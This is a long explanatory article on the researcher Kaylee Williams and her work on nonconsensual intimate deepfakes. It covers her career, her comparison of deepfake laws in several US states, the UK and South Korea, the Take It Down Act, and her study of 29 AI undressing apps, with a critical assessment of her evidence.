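# Kaylee Williams: research and writing on nonconsensual intimate deepfakes

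## Williams's career and her move from disinformation to intimate deepfakes

Kaylee Williams is a doctoral researcher at Columbia Journalism School in New York and a freelance journalist. She studies how people use generative AI (software that produces new images, video, sound or text) to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. Since 2023 she has published two analyses of laws against the practice and a study of 29 apps that make such pictures. She has also co-written reports on online violence against women in public life for UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality. She researched disinformation before her doctorate.

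A deepfake is an image, video or audio clip made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to do or say something they did not. In *US States Struggle to Define "Deepfakes" and Related Terms*, Williams (2024) draws on the journalist Samantha Cole's reporting to trace the word to a Reddit community whose members built face-swapping software in 2017 and used it to put women into pornographic scenes without their consent. The word first referred to video, and later also to manipulated photographs and invented audio. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American advocacy group, advises lawmakers to use "sexually explicit digital forgeries" instead because abusers coined "deepfake". Williams reports this advice but still uses "deepfake", as do many of the laws she writes about.

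Nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) is sexual or nude images of a person, authentic or synthetic, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. An intimate deepfake is synthetic NCII that shows a real person. Williams called it a "nonconsensual pornographic deepfake" in 2023 and was using the shorter name by 2024. An undressing app, or "nudify" app, is a website or app that uses AI to turn an ordinary photo of someone into a sexual image.

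Williams's author notes place all of this within technology-facilitated gender-based violence (TFGBV), in which people use digital tools to commit or amplify harm against others because of their gender. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025), the first of the UN Women reports, includes image-based abuse, doxxing (publishing someone's private details) and gendered disinformation in its definition of such violence against women. Under that definition, Williams's old subject, disinformation, overlaps with her new one, intimate deepfakes.

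### Education and posts

Williams has a Master of Arts in political science from Columbia University. Before starting her doctorate, she was a research fellow at Harvard University's Shorenstein Center, which studies media, politics and public policy. She investigated coordinated disinformation and cyberharassment campaigns there, according to *Kaylee Williams*, an undated contributor biography from Tech Policy Press. None of her biographies dates the fellowship, names a publication from it, or lists an earlier job in media or technology.

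Williams was already a PhD student in communications at Columbia when she published *Exploring Legal Approaches to Regulating Nonconsensual Deepfake Pornography* in May 2023, so her Harvard fellowship must have come before then. During her doctorate she also co-wrote an article for the *Columbia Journalism Review* with Sarah Grevy Gotfredsen, a fellow at Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism whose work covers influence operations that use news media. Their undated author note describes Williams as a PhD student and former Harvard fellow.

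She next worked as a research associate at the International Center for Journalists (ICFJ), a nonprofit that supports reporters around the world. Goodman, Williams and Hendrix (2025), in *Synthetic Media Policy*, give her that title in a list of people who attended a meeting in December 2024. The article came out in May 2025, so she held the post by then. Tech Policy Press prints the same ICFJ biography under her 2023 article, but that is the site's standing biography for her, and the note at the top of the article mentions only Columbia.

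By December 2025 she had become a senior researcher with the Information Integrity Initiative, a project of TheNerve, a digital forensics lab that the Nobel laureate Maria Ressa founded. Julie Posetti, who directs the initiative and is the first author of the UN Women reports, was previously ICFJ's global director of research. ICFJ was a partner in the survey behind those reports. Williams therefore changed employers but stayed among some of the same people and on related work.

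Tech Policy Press still lists Williams as a research associate at the International Center for Journalists and a PhD "student", while the more recent UN Women reports list her at TheNerve and as a PhD "candidate". At American universities, "candidate" usually means someone who has passed the qualifying examinations and has the dissertation left to finish. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the second report in the UN Women series, still called her a candidate in April 2026. Its author notes had evidently been updated since the first report in December, because they listed co-author Nermine Aboulez as having a doctorate she had still been pursuing then. Williams's doctorate was therefore unfinished in April 2026. The notes describe her research subject as technology-facilitated gender-based violence, with an emphasis on generative AI and nonconsensual intimate imagery,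 but don't give a title for her dissertation.

### The argument about political deepfakes

Williams has not published an account of why she changed subjects, but her 2023 article shows how she connects the two. It opens with the fear, dominant in public discussion of deepfakes after 2017, that authoritarian governments, extremists or hackers would use fake video to defame politicians and undermine democracy. Her main example is a digitally altered video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, which spread on Facebook in May 2019. CNBC and Axios ran headlines warning about the 2020 elections. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing soon afterwards, Representative Adam Schiff spoke of a technology with "the capacity to disrupt entire campaigns".

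Williams objects that these warnings were about what might happen someday, while a different harm was already common. Most deepfake videos online were pornographic, and their makers had almost never asked the women in them for consent. Sexual deepfakes had also come first. The Reddit users whom Cole reported on began with film stars and singers because the software of the time learned a face from a large set of still pictures, and high-quality pictures of celebrities were easy to download. The US Government Accountability Office, in a description reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019 Present*, puts the usual requirement at hundreds or thousands of images. Once they could make videos of celebrities, the Reddit users traded tips for working from fewer pictures, so that they could make videos of friends, former classmates and coworkers. Reddit banned the group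 in 2018, but others carried on elsewhere, and developers built the method into consumer apps that needed little skill.

To show that alarm about politics hid the sexual abuse, Williams cites headlines and a hearing as evidence of the alarm, and a count of videos as evidence of the abuse. The headlines and hearing illustrate the alarm well enough, but they don't measure how much attention each problem received. The count can show which use of deepfakes was more common but not which was more dangerous, since a single convincing fake on the eve of an election could do damage far out of proportion to its share of the total. Her argument holds even if political deepfakes are dangerous, as long as a large and present harm was getting too little notice from the press and governments. The count is good evidence that the harm was large and present, but not that it was getting too little notice.

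There was less evidence about how the abuse affects its victims. Williams acknowledges that in 2023 few studies had looked specifically at intimate deepfakes. She relies instead on research into image-based sexual abuse in general, whose victims report more post-traumatic stress, anxiety, depression, suicidal thoughts and trouble keeping a job than other people do. It is reasonable to expect similar effects from synthetic images, especially if employers or relatives might see them, but that research doesn't establish how similar.

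### The Deeptrace count and later figures

According to Williams, the Amsterdam research firm Deeptrace estimated in 2019 that there were about 15,000 deepfakes on the open internet, twice as many as the year before, and that 96 percent of the videos were pornographic. That leaves about 600 videos of every other kind, including political ones. All the sexual deepfakes Deeptrace observed showed women, and about a quarter showed female K-pop singers.

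These numbers are now historical, and even for 2019 they have limits. A count of the open internet tends to miss what people share in private chats, and Williams's article describes a South Korean case in which abusers on the messaging service Telegram made intimate deepfakes of their victims. Deeptrace could conclude only that the pornographic videos were likely nonconsensual. It also concluded that deepfake pornography "exclusively targets and harms women", which a survey of publicly posted videos can't prove, though all the people targeted in the videos it surveyed were women. A count of videos is also a poor guide to the number of still images, the form of deepfake that undressing apps mainly made familiar.

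Williams suspected that the estimate of the total was too low. She cites the journalist Jennifer Savin, who found that a Google search for "deepfake porn" returned more than 57 million web pages in October 2022 and that search interest had risen 31 percent in a year. The rise in searches is a fair sign of growing demand. The 57 million is much weaker evidence, because the results also include news stories, discussions and legal commentary that contain the phrase, so it shouldn't be compared with 15,000 videos.

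More recently, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that monitors online platforms, analysed a single app and reported that it had generated over three million "nudified" images by January 2026, at one point 6,700 an hour. Posetti and colleagues cite the analysis in their April 2026 report. At that rate, the app would have needed less than two and a half hours to produce 15,000 images. The comparison with Deeptrace's count is loose, because Deeptrace counted videos that were online and the Center estimated images that an app had made, many of which may never have been posted, but it gives an idea of how much the scale has changed. Neither Savin's figures nor the Center's update the 96 percent, because they do not compare sexual deepfakes with political ones.

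### Why deception matters less

Disinformation works when people believe it, but intimate deepfakes, Williams points out in the 2023 article, are mostly labelled as fake, and websites list them beside other AI-generated pornography. Their makers are usually after sexual gratification, and the person shown may never learn that the video exists. Williams quotes Lee So-eun, a researcher at the Korea Press Foundation, who describes people taking someone they have admired and placing her, against her will, in situations that would otherwise be impossible. These motives are the basis of Williams's later objection to the intent requirement, a clause under which an offence exists only if the accused meant to harm, harass or coerce the person shown. Such a law may not cover a man who says he made the video out of admiration.

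Some of the damage still depends on viewers being fooled, or at least unsure. The same article quotes Karen Hao, then senior AI editor at *MIT Technology Review*, on women who received rape and death threats because the public did not know that the videos of them were fake. Hao also describes a victim having to answer for the images at job interviews and on dates. Williams's distinction holds for the typical maker's purpose, but less well for what happens after a clip leaves the site where it was labelled.

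Williams returned to the point two years later in *Synthetic Media Policy*, which she wrote with Ellen P. Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, and Justin Hendrix, the editor of Tech Policy Press. It summarises a roundtable of 20 people in Washington on December 13, 2024, including computer scientists, lawyers and researchers from technology companies, and covers political deception, fraud and sexual abuse together. Goodman and colleagues caution that the findings do not match the precise views of every participant, so any given finding may not be Williams's own view.

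Much of the discussion was about two common proposals for dealing with deceptive media, detection and labelling. Detection uses forensic software to examine a file for signs of AI. The experts at the meeting said that even the best tools can only estimate how likely an image is to be synthetic, and that they are too slow and expensive to run on everything people post. With labelling, a platform tells viewers that AI made or altered an image. Earlier research on fact-checking labels suggests that they reduce the spread of falsehoods only modestly and can backfire, because readers start to assume that anything unlabelled is true.

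Labels have a more basic problem when applied to intimate deepfakes. One participant, unnamed in the article, said that creators often label sexual deepfakes themselves and share them on sites devoted to AI-generated material. A viewer who knows the picture is fake is still looking at a sexual picture of a woman who never agreed to it. Goodman and colleagues conclude that labels cannot remedy this kind of harm because the content's purpose is to abuse the person in it, regardless of whether it is authentic. Williams had made a similar argument in 2023, and it is persuasive about the abuse itself. But Hao's examples suggest that a label that stayed attached to the image might still spare some victims from having to prove it was fake.

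All three articles, from May 2023, September 2024 and May 2025, appeared in Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit outlet on technology and democracy. Williams is an occasional contributor there. According to her biography on the site, she covers technology policy and social media platforms as a freelance journalist "when time permits", alongside her academic research.

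## Williams's case for criminal laws against intimate deepfakes

In May 2023 few governments had a law specifically for intimate deepfakes. Williams compared four such laws, from California, Virginia, the United Kingdom and South Korea, to find what other lawmakers should copy. She left out China, whose law she calls one of the most restrictive in the world, because she wanted models for countries that protect free speech. She also left out Canada and Australia, which cover synthetic images in their general laws on nonconsensual pornography. Williams thinks that approach is too weak where speech has strong protection. She cites the law professor Danielle Citron, who says that deepfake videos have historically counted as "artistic expression", and concludes that a law has to name them as sexual abuse.

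Williams ends by arguing that a good law must ban the creation of intimate deepfakes as well as their distribution, must not require malice, and must allow imprisonment. She calls a law that fails to meet even one of these requirements "essentially useless from the perspective of victims".

### Four laws and one unshared image

The table shows the four laws as they stood when she wrote, with three corrections to her account that the next part explains.

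| Law | Making an image without sharing it | Motive required | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 602 (2019) | Not covered | None, though the person must have known, or in some cases should have known, that there was no consent | Civil damages only |
| Virginia, HB 2678 (2019) | Not covered | Intent to coerce, harass or intimidate | Up to 12 months in jail |
| UK, Online Safety Bill (still before Parliament) | Not covered | None | Prison, up to two years in the act as passed |
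| South Korea, 2020 revision of its sex crimes act | Covered only if the maker means to distribute it | No malice | Up to five years, or seven for distribution for profit |

Williams criticises California's law using the example of a coworker or neighbour who makes intimate deepfakes of someone for his own entertainment. The person depicted cannot sue him under that law if he has not disclosed the images.

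A woman can sue a man who sends an intimate deepfake of her to a friend, and Louk (2026), in *Deepfakes, Real Enforcement Challenges*, puts the statutory damages at up to $150,000. Williams's second complaint about this law is that a defendant can claim he didn't know the woman had not consented. Louk's account of the statute suggests that this excuse is weaker than Williams thought for someone who shares an image he made himself, because he is liable if he reasonably should have known. It seems stronger than she thought for someone who passes on another person's image, because he is liable only if he actually knew.

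In Virginia the man has again committed no offence, since he has shared nothing. Sharing the image might not be an offence either, because the prosecution would have to prove that he meant to coerce, harass or intimidate his colleague, and he claims to have acted out of admiration. Under the UK bill, sharing the picture would have been an offence despite his motive, but Williams points out that the bill did not cover private creation. She therefore expected forums where people trade tips on making deepfakes to stay popular in Britain.

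Williams thinks only South Korea would convict him straight away. She calls its law the "gold standard" because it bans creating intimate deepfakes, requires no proof of malice and carries a prison sentence.

### What the Korean and British laws provide

The text of South Korea's law does not support Williams on creation. Article 14-2 of the *성폭력범죄의 처벌 등에 관한 특례법*, as it stood from July 2022 (Ministry of Government Legislation (법제처), 2022), punishes a person who edits or synthesises someone's face, body or voice into a sexual form against that person's will, but only if he does so in order to distribute the result. Distribution includes selling, renting, providing and public showing. A man who makes a picture to look at alone would therefore go unpunished in South Korea too, unless a prosecutor could show that he had planned to pass it on.

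South Korea removed that condition in 2024. Before then, CBS News reported, it was illegal to create a sexual deepfake "with the intention of distributing the content". On September 26, the National Assembly passed an amendment that raised the maximum sentence to seven years and applied it regardless of that intention, according to The Star's *South Korea to criminalise watching or possessing sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024). The amendment also made possession punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won, according to Daum News' *Legal revisions approved to punish purchase, possession or download of deepfake porn*. The man in the example would now be guilty of both making and keeping the image.

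Williams also gives 12 years as the maximum sentence for selling access to intimate deepfakes. The act in force when she wrote set the maximum at seven years. Habitual offenders could receive up to half as much again, for a total of ten and a half years.

Williams also misstates the UK penalty, writing that people convicted of sharing intimate deepfakes would face a minimum of two years in jail. Two years is the maximum, and the government press release she quotes says only "potentially time in jail". Under the Online Safety Act 2023, that maximum applies only to people who threaten to share an image, or who share one to cause alarm, distress or humiliation or for sexual gratification. Sharing without any such purpose is still an offence, with a lower maximum, so she was right that the UK would not require malice. A man who said in his defence that he was attracted to the woman might even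 make himself liable for the more serious offence.

None of the four laws met all three of her tests in May 2023. South Korea's came closest because it was the only one that punished creation at all, but a government that copied it would also have copied the gap she criticised in California's, so her recommendations are sounder than her example. South Korea later brought its law closer to her first test, which suggests that its legislators had also come to see the distribution clause as a defect.

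A strict law is also only effective if police enforce it. *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection*, Kim's commentary for the Korea Institute of Criminology and Justice, reports that cases under Article 14-2 fell from 229 in 2021 to 144 in 2023. Police suspended 38.2 percent of the 2023 investigations, compared with 10.9 percent for digital sex crimes as a whole, and sent 71 cases to prosecutors. After a series of university cases caused a public outcry in August 2024, police began a crackdown that brought in 367 cases in a month. The amendment had had little time to affect the number of cases, so most of that rise probably came from police effort and victims becoming willing to report.

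Some evidence supports her third test, imprisonment. In a 2017 report by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, offenders named jail time as the largest deterrent to distributing intimate images, according to Mithani (2025), in *How Might Trump’s AI Executive Order Impact State Laws Regulating Nonconsensual Deepfakes?*. Offenders' own accounts are only a rough guide to what would have stopped them. South Korean police told reporters that most of the perpetrators in their deepfake cases were teenagers, and a prison term that seems right for the man in the example may seem far too harsh for a 14-year-old. Mithani describes an American nonprofit, MyOwn Image, that works with states on laws with realistic consequences for child offenders. Williams does not distinguish by age in her three tests.

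### Definitions and intent clauses in the American states

By September 2024, 21 US states had made it a crime to distribute intimate deepfakes of adults or had given victims a right to sue, Williams reported, citing a new tracker from the consumer group Public Citizen. Public Citizen itself counted 23 states, apparently because it included those that protected only minors. The states took different approaches. New York, for example, amended its existing law on intimate images, while New Hampshire treated the deepfakes as a form of fraud.

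State laws also defined deepfakes differently. Texas defined a deepfake as a video "created with the intent to deceive" that seems to show a real person doing something that never happened. This excludes still pictures and arguably any video its maker has labelled as fake. Minnesota's definition includes photographs, electronic images and sound recordings. Williams gives the example of a young woman whose Instagram profile photo someone has turned into an explicit image. She would probably have had a case in California but not in Texas. This comparison describes the law in 2024, and Texas has since enacted another law that covers adults, SB 441.

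California and Minnesota required a deepfake to be realistic enough to fool a reasonable person. Williams accepts that this keeps parodies and joke greeting cards out of court, but she worries that it may also exclude crude or labeled images, even though the women in them are just as exposed. The two groups are easy to separate in principle, since a holiday card is not sexually explicit. A realism test is therefore less necessary in a law confined to explicit images of real people than in a law about deepfakes in general, although explicit satire would remain a hard case.

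Some states had responded to objections to the word "deepfake" by switching to terms such as "synthetic media" or "counterfeit intimate image", but none had adopted the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative's preferred phrase. Williams found it unclear whether a different word would help prosecutors. The Minnesota and Texas laws suggest that the definition matters more, since both used "deepfake" but only one covered photographs. Few states defined "artificial intelligence". One reason, in her view, is that a precise technical definition could be obsolete within months.

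Williams considered intent the most significant difference between the state laws. Washington and Iowa made it a crime to publish an intimate deepfake in every instance. Hawaii required an intent to substantially harm the person depicted, or an act of revenge. Georgia's law applied only when the post was harassment or caused financial loss, and served no legitimate purpose. Legislators wrote these clauses to protect free speech, but she warns that they offer a defense to someone who says he made the deepfake out of admiration. News reports from South Korea show that many makers give this explanation. Georgia's clause protects such a person less than Hawaii's does, because a victim who lost her job over the image could point to the financial loss regardless of how he felt about her.

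Williams wanted Congress to end this variation. She compared it with state laws on so-called revenge porn, which by then existed in 49 states and had given victims unequal protection for over a decade.

### Free speech and the Take It Down Act

Williams uses the work of Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who leads the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, to answer the usual American objection to such laws. That objection holds that the answer to harmful speech is more speech, and that restrictions may end up silencing dissent. Franks argues that a government that does nothing is still making a choice, one that favours entrenched majorities, and that failing to regulate sexual deepfakes harms the free speech of vulnerable groups more than regulation would. The argument is persuasive for published images, because a victim's denial does not take them out of circulation.

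The argument has less force for a picture that nobody else has seen, which Williams's first test would cover. She suspects that California left out creation partly to avoid a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Louk cites a 2025 ruling by a federal court in Wisconsin that shows the risk. The judge held that the Constitution protected a man's private possession of certain AI-generated child sexual abuse material, but let the distribution charge go ahead. An image of an identifiable colleague involves a real person's privacy, so the ruling does not settle whether a state could ban private creation, but it makes such a ban harder to defend in the United States than in South Korea.

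The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether the images are authentic or synthetic. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request.

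The act meets Williams's test on imprisonment but not on creation, since it covers only publication. It partly meets her test on malice. For a synthetic image of an adult, GovInfo's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the official text, requires that publication either "is intended to cause harm" or "causes harm", which includes psychological and reputational harm. An admirer who sends a deepfake of a colleague around the office can therefore be guilty if it harms her. She would still have to show that harm, however, and Williams had praised the Korean law for not requiring victims to do so.

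While the Take It Down Act was still in Congress, Williams (2025) wrote in *Free Speech Advocates Express Concerns As TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes* that it required an intent to "abuse, humiliate, harass, or degrade" the person shown. In the act as passed, that wording applies only to the offence against minors, as the National Law Review explains, and even there a wish to arouse or gratify sexual desire is enough.

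Most of the opposition was to the removal system. The Center for Democracy & Technology and other civil liberties groups told the Senate that it lacked the criminal part's exceptions for commercial pornography and matters of public concern. They expected the 48-hour deadline to push platforms towards automated filters that would delete lawful material. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation added that even copyright law, whose takedown rules people have "widely abused", has a provision against false claims, while this bill had none. Trump told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too". Greeno (2025), in *Take It Down or Take It Too Far?*, similarly argues that smaller platforms are likely to delete whatever people report because checking costs more, and that a court could strike down the platform rules as too broad.

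Williams took these objections seriously, fearing that a conservative government might use laws against deepfakes to suppress legal pornography, sex education and information about LGBTQ+ people. She responded by separating punishment from removal, and pointed to two other bills, the SHIELD Act and the DEFIANCE Act, as evidence that Congress could act against abusers without restricting lawful speech. Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions* quotes a critic who noted that even Franks's organisation, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which exists to pass laws of this kind, had said it could not support the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The forecasts that platforms would remove too much were plausible given the deadline and the missing safeguards, but they were made before any platform had to comply.

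### Other laws since 2023

The number of states with laws against sexual deepfakes has grown quickly. Public Citizen's *Tracker* listed 44 states in October 2025 with an enacted law that protects people of any age, which is the fairest comparison with Williams's 21. Ballotpedia counted 46 in January 2026, but its total includes states that protect only minors. More than half of the increase came between January and July 2025, when the number of states with any law on sexual deepfakes rose from 32 to 45, according to Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025). These totals show that Williams's call for legislation has largely succeeded at state level, but they do not show how many of the laws have an intent requirement or cover creation.

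The Take It Down Act leaves state laws in place, according to WashU Law's *Explicit Images*. State laws matter in practice because federal prosecutors can take on only so many cases, as Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mithani. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to look for "onerous" state AI laws and threatening to withhold broadband money from states that enforce them. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, thought the department was unlikely to challenge laws on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Franks noted that a president cannot cancel a state law by order, but called this order a "mafia-style warning" to legislators. Most states had already acted, so the danger she describes is mainly to future bills.

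The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue people who create, solicit or distribute intimate deepfakes of them. It had passed the Senate and was before the House in July 2026, according to *Navigating the Next Generation of Children’s Privacy Laws and Online Safety Regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis. It would help the woman in the example only if the final text covers creation without requiring an intent to disclose, a requirement South Korea's law once had. Even then, she could win only damages, which Williams considered inadequate when California offered them.

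Britain has come closer to meeting Williams's first test. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence in England and Wales to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Neither the man's admiration nor his keeping the picture to himself would be a defence.

All three of Williams's tests concern the person who makes or shares an image. In her 2023 article, she places the question of how to regulate generative AI as a whole "decidedly outside" its scope, so she does not consider what the companies behind the software should have to do. In 2025, Louk reports, California legislators addressed some of these companies by amending the statute that AB 602 had created to expressly cover nudification websites. They also gave the attorney general and city and county attorneys the power to enforce it. Because thousands of people may use one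 such site, a lawsuit that stops it can prevent more abuse than prosecuting one person under the laws Williams compared in 2023.

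## Williams's study of 29 AI undressing apps

Williams's two legal articles are about the people who make and share intimate deepfakes, while *There Are No Limits!* is about the businesses that sell them the tools. Williams (2025) analysed the features, marketing, revenue models and privacy policies of 29 undressing apps, and concluded that such apps help make the abuse of women seem normal. The journal *Violence Against Women* published the paper online on November 28, 2025.

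### How Williams chose and read the apps

Williams started with 101 candidate apps, according to *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI 'Undressing' Apps* (Bernard, 2025). She removed duplicates, apps that no longer worked, apps in Russian, and apps that did not appear to "primarily exist for the creation of NCII". This last rule excludes general photo editors, even if they can produce the same pictures. She also removed apps that did not require users or the people pictured to be adults. She did this for research ethics and legal reasons, since someone who explores an app with no age rule may come across sexual images of children.

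She then carried out a content analysis of the remaining 29 apps, recording patterns in their features, advertising and policies, with particular attention to what these implied about men and women.

### What the apps offered

All 29 apps could make sexual images of women, but only 12 could make them of men. The others returned a body with female sex characteristics when given a photo of a man. Williams concludes that developers trained the underlying models mainly on pictures of women. The outputs fit that explanation, and so does earlier research cited in *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British charity. One early tool worked only on female bodies because its training data contained no others. An app in Williams's sample called its option for men the "gay section", evidently because its developers assumed that all their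 customers were male. Nearly all the people in the apps' advertising were white or Asian women who looked to be in their late teens or early twenties.

Twenty-six of the 29 apps had a free trial or a free tier, and six sold single images or small bundles of credits as one-off purchases. As far as Williams could tell, almost all the apps' income came from subscriptions and other payments by users. About two thirds gave discounts or credits to users who recruited others.

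All but one of the apps had a privacy policy, which typically assured users that the site would store their pictures only for a limited time or delete them after download. Almost half the apps offered a way to have an image taken down. Some offered this expressly for images made without the subject's consent, which implies that their sellers expected some customers to make such images.

### The normalisation argument

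In Williams's reading, a free trial lets people make an intimate deepfake out of curiosity, and referral rewards give them a reason to introduce their friends to the app. Operators typically promise in their privacy policies not to keep the pictures indefinitely. They advertise the results as fantasy and "creative expression and storytelling", and invite users to join a community of creators. Williams connects this language to earlier research on image-based sexual abuse, which suggests that abusers often do not see their actions as harmful or as a violation of privacy. She argues that the apps trivialise abuse and contribute to a "pervasive normalization" of gender-based violence, which discourages women from taking part in public life.

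The referral schemes are the best evidence for this, because rewarding users for recruiting others is plainly an attempt to spread the practice. Free trials are weaker evidence, since all kinds of software companies use them to find customers. The privacy promises may even be evidence against it, since a man who thought that making these pictures was normal would have little need for secrecy. Bernard takes the policies as a sign that sellers know the pictures could compromise their customers. The promises are better evidence that the apps make the abuse feel safe. Merely having a privacy policy means little, because Apple and Google require every app in their stores to link to one, according to *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026).

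A larger problem with the inference is that a content analysis of marketing text can show what sellers promise but not whether users read the text, believe it or act differently because of it. The influence could also run the other way, with sellers repeating attitudes their customers already hold. To find out, a researcher would have to measure people's attitudes before and after they used an app, or compare users with similar people who had never tried one.

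Research on users supports part of her argument. For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025) interviewed 10 perpetrators and 15 victims in Australia in June 2024, and examined how perpetrators justify and minimise their behaviour. Williams describes the same attitude, but interviews with ten people found through a recruitment company can't show how common it is, or that an app's marketing caused it. Flynn and colleagues also describe an American survey in which most respondents considered creating a sexual deepfake unacceptable, though they were more tolerant of searching for one and viewing it. Those who found creation acceptable most often said they saw no harm in it. On this evidence, "pervasive" is too strong a description of attitudes to making the images.

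ISD analysed 109,972 posts from more than 30 platforms, written between December 2025 and early March 2026. One poster compared undressing to editing in Photoshop and argued that it could not be illegal because the naked version of the picture does not really exist. On one anonymous message board, users called the people who fulfilled their requests "wizards", and some of these creators said they did it for the approval. These posts largely fit Williams's idea that abusers fail to recognise harm. That idea explains only some abusers, though, because others knew the harm and wanted it. One poster asked for images of a teacher in order to endanger her job. The message board also directed its users mostly to open-source software, so the marketing of commercial apps is probably not the main source of the attitudes there.

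*Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, a national survey of American teenagers, reports that a significant percentage had used generative AI to make sexualised images, including with undressing apps, but that most of this use seemed exploratory rather than habitual. Free trials cater to that kind of curiosity. The survey gives less support to the idea that trying an app leads to routine use.

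### What the sample leaves out

Williams had good reason to exclude apps without an adults-only rule, but doing so probably removed much of the market. ISD checked 163 sites that were accessible from the UK in April 2026. Only two verified that users were adults, 61 asked users to click a button saying they were, and the other 100 had no age check or disclaimer. Some of those 100 may have had an age rule in their terms of service, which would have met Williams's criterion. But operators who write an age rule are also more likely to write a privacy policy and a takedown procedure, so her figures for both are probably too high for the market as a whole.

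The exclusion also leaves out the apps most relevant to children. For the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026), investigators created accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy and found 135 apps with undressing functions available to him. Parental controls did not stop the accounts from downloading dozens of them.

Her rule about an app's primary purpose also excludes a large group of apps that can undress people but aren't advertised for it. Daffalla and colleagues tested 155 face-swap apps with AI-generated pictures, and 109 of them placed a clothed person's face on a nude body in all four trials. None of the apps' store descriptions mentioned this use. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, reports on a network of more than 400 apps and websites that pose as harmless tools and reveal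 their real function only after installation. A user of an ordinary face-swap app may never see the slogans that Williams analysed. Such apps should do less to normalise the abuse if the slogans are what make it seem normal, but they may do more if the cause is ease of access, because they make undressing someone an ordinary photo-editing feature.

Williams removed duplicates, but some of her 29 apps may still share an undisclosed owner, in which case some of her counts include the same owner's decision more than once. When ISD looked closely at 28 busy sites, it found at least 12 clusters of domains that appeared to share an operator.

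### An earlier study of 20 websites

Computer scientists had already studied the same kind of business. Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined 20 websites in July 2024, so their figures are now dated. They used a walkthrough, in which a researcher goes through a site as a customer would, from the first page to closing the account, and records each screen. Two researchers coded the first ten sites separately and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), and one of them then coded the other ten. The team uploaded no photographs, so their results, too, describe what sellers advertised.

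Both studies found that these services mainly targeted women. Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women. Only half mentioned that users needed the consent of the person pictured, and just seven did so outside their terms of service.

The results differ more on price. Gibson and colleagues found free features on 14 of 20 sites, compared with Williams's 26 of 29. Only eight of the 14 offered a free nude image, and all eight blurred it or covered it with a large watermark to make the user pay. Counting free tiers can therefore overstate how much people get for free. Paid images were also cheap, at an average of 31 cents each on the automated sites' lowest paid tier.

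Five of the 20 sites rewarded any user who brought in a new user, a much smaller share than the two thirds Williams found. Eight had affiliate programmes, which paid selected promoters a share of the revenue from new customers. Sites that disclosed this share paid 25 to 50 percent. If no site had both kinds of scheme, 13 of the 20 had one, which is close to Williams's proportion, so the results may differ partly because the two studies counted different things as referrals. The two samples are too different to show that referral schemes had spread since 2024.

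Gibson and colleagues also found that of the 17 sites where users could open an account, only one let them delete it, and two sites charged extra to delete a user's history. Sites may therefore keep more information about their customers than the privacy policies in Williams's sample suggest.

### The size of the market

Neither study measured how many people use these services, but Indicator, a publication on digital deception, has tried to. *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis, 2025) estimated the trade's revenue from a review of 85 websites. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* and *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) give traffic figures for leading sites a year apart.

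| Period | What was counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 85 websites | Up to $36 million a year in revenue | Mantzarlis |
| October 2025 | Ten leading websites | Over 10 million visits in the month | Indicator |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 websites, including face-swap and general editing tools | 40.1 million unique visitors a month | ISD |
| October 2026 | The ten most-visited websites | Over 38 million visits in the month | Mantzarlis |
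| Total up to October 2026 | 135 apps in the Apple and Google stores | 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue | Tech Transparency Project |

Indicator's two counts suggest that traffic to the leading sites almost quadrupled in a year, though the ten sites may differ between counts. ISD's figure isn't directly comparable because it covers a wider range of tools and counts visitors instead of visits.

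The totals for store apps are much larger because they cover everything the apps do, which for many includes ordinary photo and video editing. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* gave 705 million downloads and $117 million for a different set of apps earlier in 2026. The dollar figure rose to $3.9 billion within months mostly because the investigators included different apps. The $36 million estimate is more relevant to businesses like those Williams studied, although it predates most of the growth in traffic.

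### Beyond takedown duties

Williams concludes that duties to remove images, such as those in the Take It Down Act, are not enough because they apply only after an image exists and someone has found it. She wants policymakers to look at the infrastructure, financial incentives and "cultural framings" that encourage the abuse. She considers consistent enforcement "nearly impossible" even where laws prohibit the abuse, because creators are largely anonymous, the apps are decentralised, and American platforms have broad immunity for what their users post.

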